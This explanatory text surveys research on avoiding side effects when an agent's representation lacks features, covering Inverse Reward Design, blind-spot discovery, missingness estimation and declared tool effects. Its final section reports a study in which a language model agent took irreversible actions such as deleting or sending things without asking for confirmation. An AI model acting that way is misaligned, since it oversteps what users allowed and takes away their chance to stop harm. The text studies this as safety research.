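$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w)$$

where $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards, $P(w)$ is the prior, and $\tilde{Z}(w)$ adjusts for how well other reward functions would have done by the same standards. The training environment contains no lava, so its count in $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero, and every possible weight for lava fits the evidence equally well. The robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

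It then draws a set of weights from this distribution and plans for the worst of them at each step:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{s_t \in \xi} \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(s_t)$$

Here $\xi$ is a route and $\phi(s_t)$ lists the features of the square it reaches at time $t$. If the sampled weights for lava are $-5$, 0 and 5, the robot treats lava as worth $-5$ and drives around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried using the single worst sample for the whole route, but this was less reliable because one sample had to be the worst for every type of terrain at once. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design (2023)*, which builds on IRD, describes the aim as avoiding states whose reward has high variance.

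Planning for the worst case requires a reference point, much as an impact measure needs a baseline. If the initial state counts as zero under every sampled reward function, a very uncertain robot will try to stay where it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by using the average features from training as the reference point. They think this worked because the test maps were similar to the training maps apart from the lava, and they expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

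"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method, IRD, on grid maps with 5% lava and counted the runs in which the robot entered the lava. When the representation had an indicator for lava, the IRD robot reliably avoided it, while a robot that took Alice's reward function literally could drive straight through because the function did not list lava.

In a harder version, each type of terrain produced a different distribution of 50 numbers instead of an indicator. IRD did about as well as before when Alice's reward was a linear function of these numbers, but much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target. The classifier had no category for lava, so it could mistake a lava square for the target, like an encoder that discards the difference between them.

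IRD covers some cases that an impact measure doesn't, since it makes a robot avoid unfamiliar ground even if crossing it would change nothing. But it can't tell good from bad either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and they expect the key to solving this will be asking the designer follow-up questions. IRD also needs the true reward to be roughly a weighted sum of the available features, and it solves a planning problem many times during inference.

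### Learning where the agent is blind

People can often see features that the agent can't. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) use this difference to find situations where a missing feature matters. For example, a car trained in a simulator without ambulances may be unable to tell a road with an ambulance from one without, so more practice in the simulator can't teach it to pull over for one.

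A represented state is a blind spot if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks like that state to the agent. Feedback on a blind spot is contradictory, because a person approves the action on one occasion and rejects it on another. A single rejection proves that the state is a blind spot, even after a hundred approvals. If the agent only watches a person do the task, seeing the person act differently doesn't prove that the agent's choice was unacceptable, since both actions may have been fine.

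The method first estimates how noisy the labels are and combines the labels for each state into one judgement. It then trains a random forest to predict blind spots in states without feedback. This works only if blind spots correlate with features the agent has. For example, a car that can't recognise ambulances may still be able to use a vehicle's size or colour.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this in two simple games. In one, a version of FlappyBird, the agent has to fly low near copper pipes and high near steel ones, but can't observe the material. The table shows the results when a simulated person objected only to serious mistakes. The agent asked for the right action whenever it predicted a blind spot.

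| How the agent decided when to ask | Reward | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Always asked | 12.7 | 100% |
| Never asked | −316 | 0% |
| Learned from corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Learned from demonstrations, counting every difference as a possible mistake | −186 | 23% |
| Learned from demonstrations, checking each difference with the person | −373 | 5% |

With corrections, the agent closed about 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, while asking 14% of the time. The result in the last row is worse than never asking. The demonstrator flew low near copper pipes from the start, so the agent got no feedback on the dangerous positions it would later reach by flying high.

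This approach could protect the pot plant, because the robot could learn from the owner's corrections that the windowsill is a blind spot and ask before spraying cleaning fluid there. It would not work if the owner moved the plant to a random place every day, because nothing in the representation would predict where it was. The approach also relies on somebody noticing the harm.

### Adding the missing feature

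Ramakrishnan and colleagues see discovering blind spots as a first step towards improving the representation. Contradictory feedback, like that in the box-pushing task when the surface type is missing, can also guide this step. An agent that still has its raw observations can look for a feature that explains why people only sometimes object to the same recorded action.

Suppose people objected to 8 of 20 pushes. If all 8 took place on a rug and the other 12 on bare floor, the agent should add the surface to its representation. If they objected to 4 of 10 pushes in the morning and 4 of 10 in the afternoon, the time of day doesn't explain the objections. With few labels, however, the agent may find a false explanation. A random yes-or-no feature has a 1 in 8 chance of perfectly separating two objections from two approvals, so on average two or three out of 20 irrelevant features would do so.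 With 20 labels, the chance for each feature is about 1 in 500,000. Real feedback is also inconsistent for reasons other than missing features, such as two family members disagreeing about the rug.

Such a search can recover a discarded feature. Once the representation includes the rug, the generic penalty can also cover damage to it, including kinds nobody has objected to yet. An AUP agent would first have to learn new Q-values for goals that involve the rug.

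If the robot doesn't sense a feature, the recorded data may contain nothing about it. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest that people can then change the environment instead of the agent, which they call environment shaping. For example, the owner could put the plant on a shelf the robot can't reach. The robot doesn't need to know about the side effect, but the owner does, and the arrangement may stop working if the robot's behaviour changes often.

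### Estimating how much is missing

A designer who learns a penalty from demonstrations may want to know how much the demonstrators saw that the data doesn't contain. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) estimate this in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the actions of people who are presumably trying to maximise it.

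In one example from Benac and colleagues, doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the data leaves out blood pressure, someone using standard methods may conclude that B is better and that the doctors make mistakes 25% of the time. Benac and colleagues instead assume that the doctors are competent, and look for the smallest amount of extra information that would make their choices optimal.

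The method first fits one reward function to all the recorded episodes and freezes it. It then adds local adjustments to the reward separately for each episode, keeping them as small as possible while still explaining the choices that the frozen function doesn't. The average size of these adjustments is the estimate of how much the frozen function is missing.

They checked this on navigation tasks with known hidden information. The size was 1.2 and 1.1 in two tasks where the expert knew one hidden yes-or-no fact, and 2.7 in a task with two such facts. The adjustments were concentrated where the hidden facts affected the expert's choice. In a simulator of cancer treatment, hiding more of the patient's state raised the size from 0.54 to 0.91 and then to 1.65.

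They also used records of intensive care patients with low blood pressure. The estimate was 13.66 when the data contained only the time, 13.56 with some uninformative measurements added, and 5.63 with all the recorded features. It therefore seems to track information that matters for decisions, not just the number of columns. The remaining 5.63 may reflect things that clinicians noticed at the bedside, but it could also reflect ordinary mistakes and differences between doctors, which the method assumes are small.

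A designer could use this to decide where to trust a learned penalty, and how much. If people take an unexplained detour around one corner of a room, the corner may contain something missing from the data. The method can't identify what it is, though. It also detects only features that influenced somebody's choices, so it would miss a fragile object in a place where no demonstrator had a reason to go.

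### Declaring effects in advance

An agent doesn't need a sensor for an effect if someone has told it what its actions do. Kovalenko and Redchych apply this idea to language models that use software tools. Each tool has a label for how harmful it is, and a declaration of which resources it reads and writes and whether repeating a call duplicates its effect. A program can then replay a record of the agent's calls and check without a human reviewer that, for example, the agent looked up a calendar event before changing it.

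The same idea could work for the pot plant. If the maker of a cleaning fluid declares that it kills plants, and the owner tells the robot there is a plant on the windowsill, the robot can add a variable for the plant to its model and predict its death without observing it. The RR penalty for killing the plant then rises from 0 to 0.5. Somebody still has to think of the effect, but a manufacturer can do this once for all homes, without knowing how much each owner cares about plants.

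An agent that has a declaration may still not act on it. On 498 office tasks, a small language model took 94 irreversible actions, such as deleting or sending something, without asking. The first version that Kovalenko and Redchych trained took none. But on 547 online-shopping tasks with unfamiliar tools, the original model took 7 such actions, while two trained versions took 24 and 37. The models seem to have associated asking with the names of particular tools, and they had not seen the declarations during training.

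Kovalenko and Redchych then trained another version with the effects written into the tool descriptions and some tools renamed. It made 19 unconfirmed irreversible calls, compared with 24 for the otherwise identical version, and confirmed 50% of purchases before making them, up from 32%. The drop in violations per task was not statistically significant. An impact measure could use such declarations more directly, because it would compute the penalty from the declared effects rather than depend on a habit that the model may not carry over to new tools.
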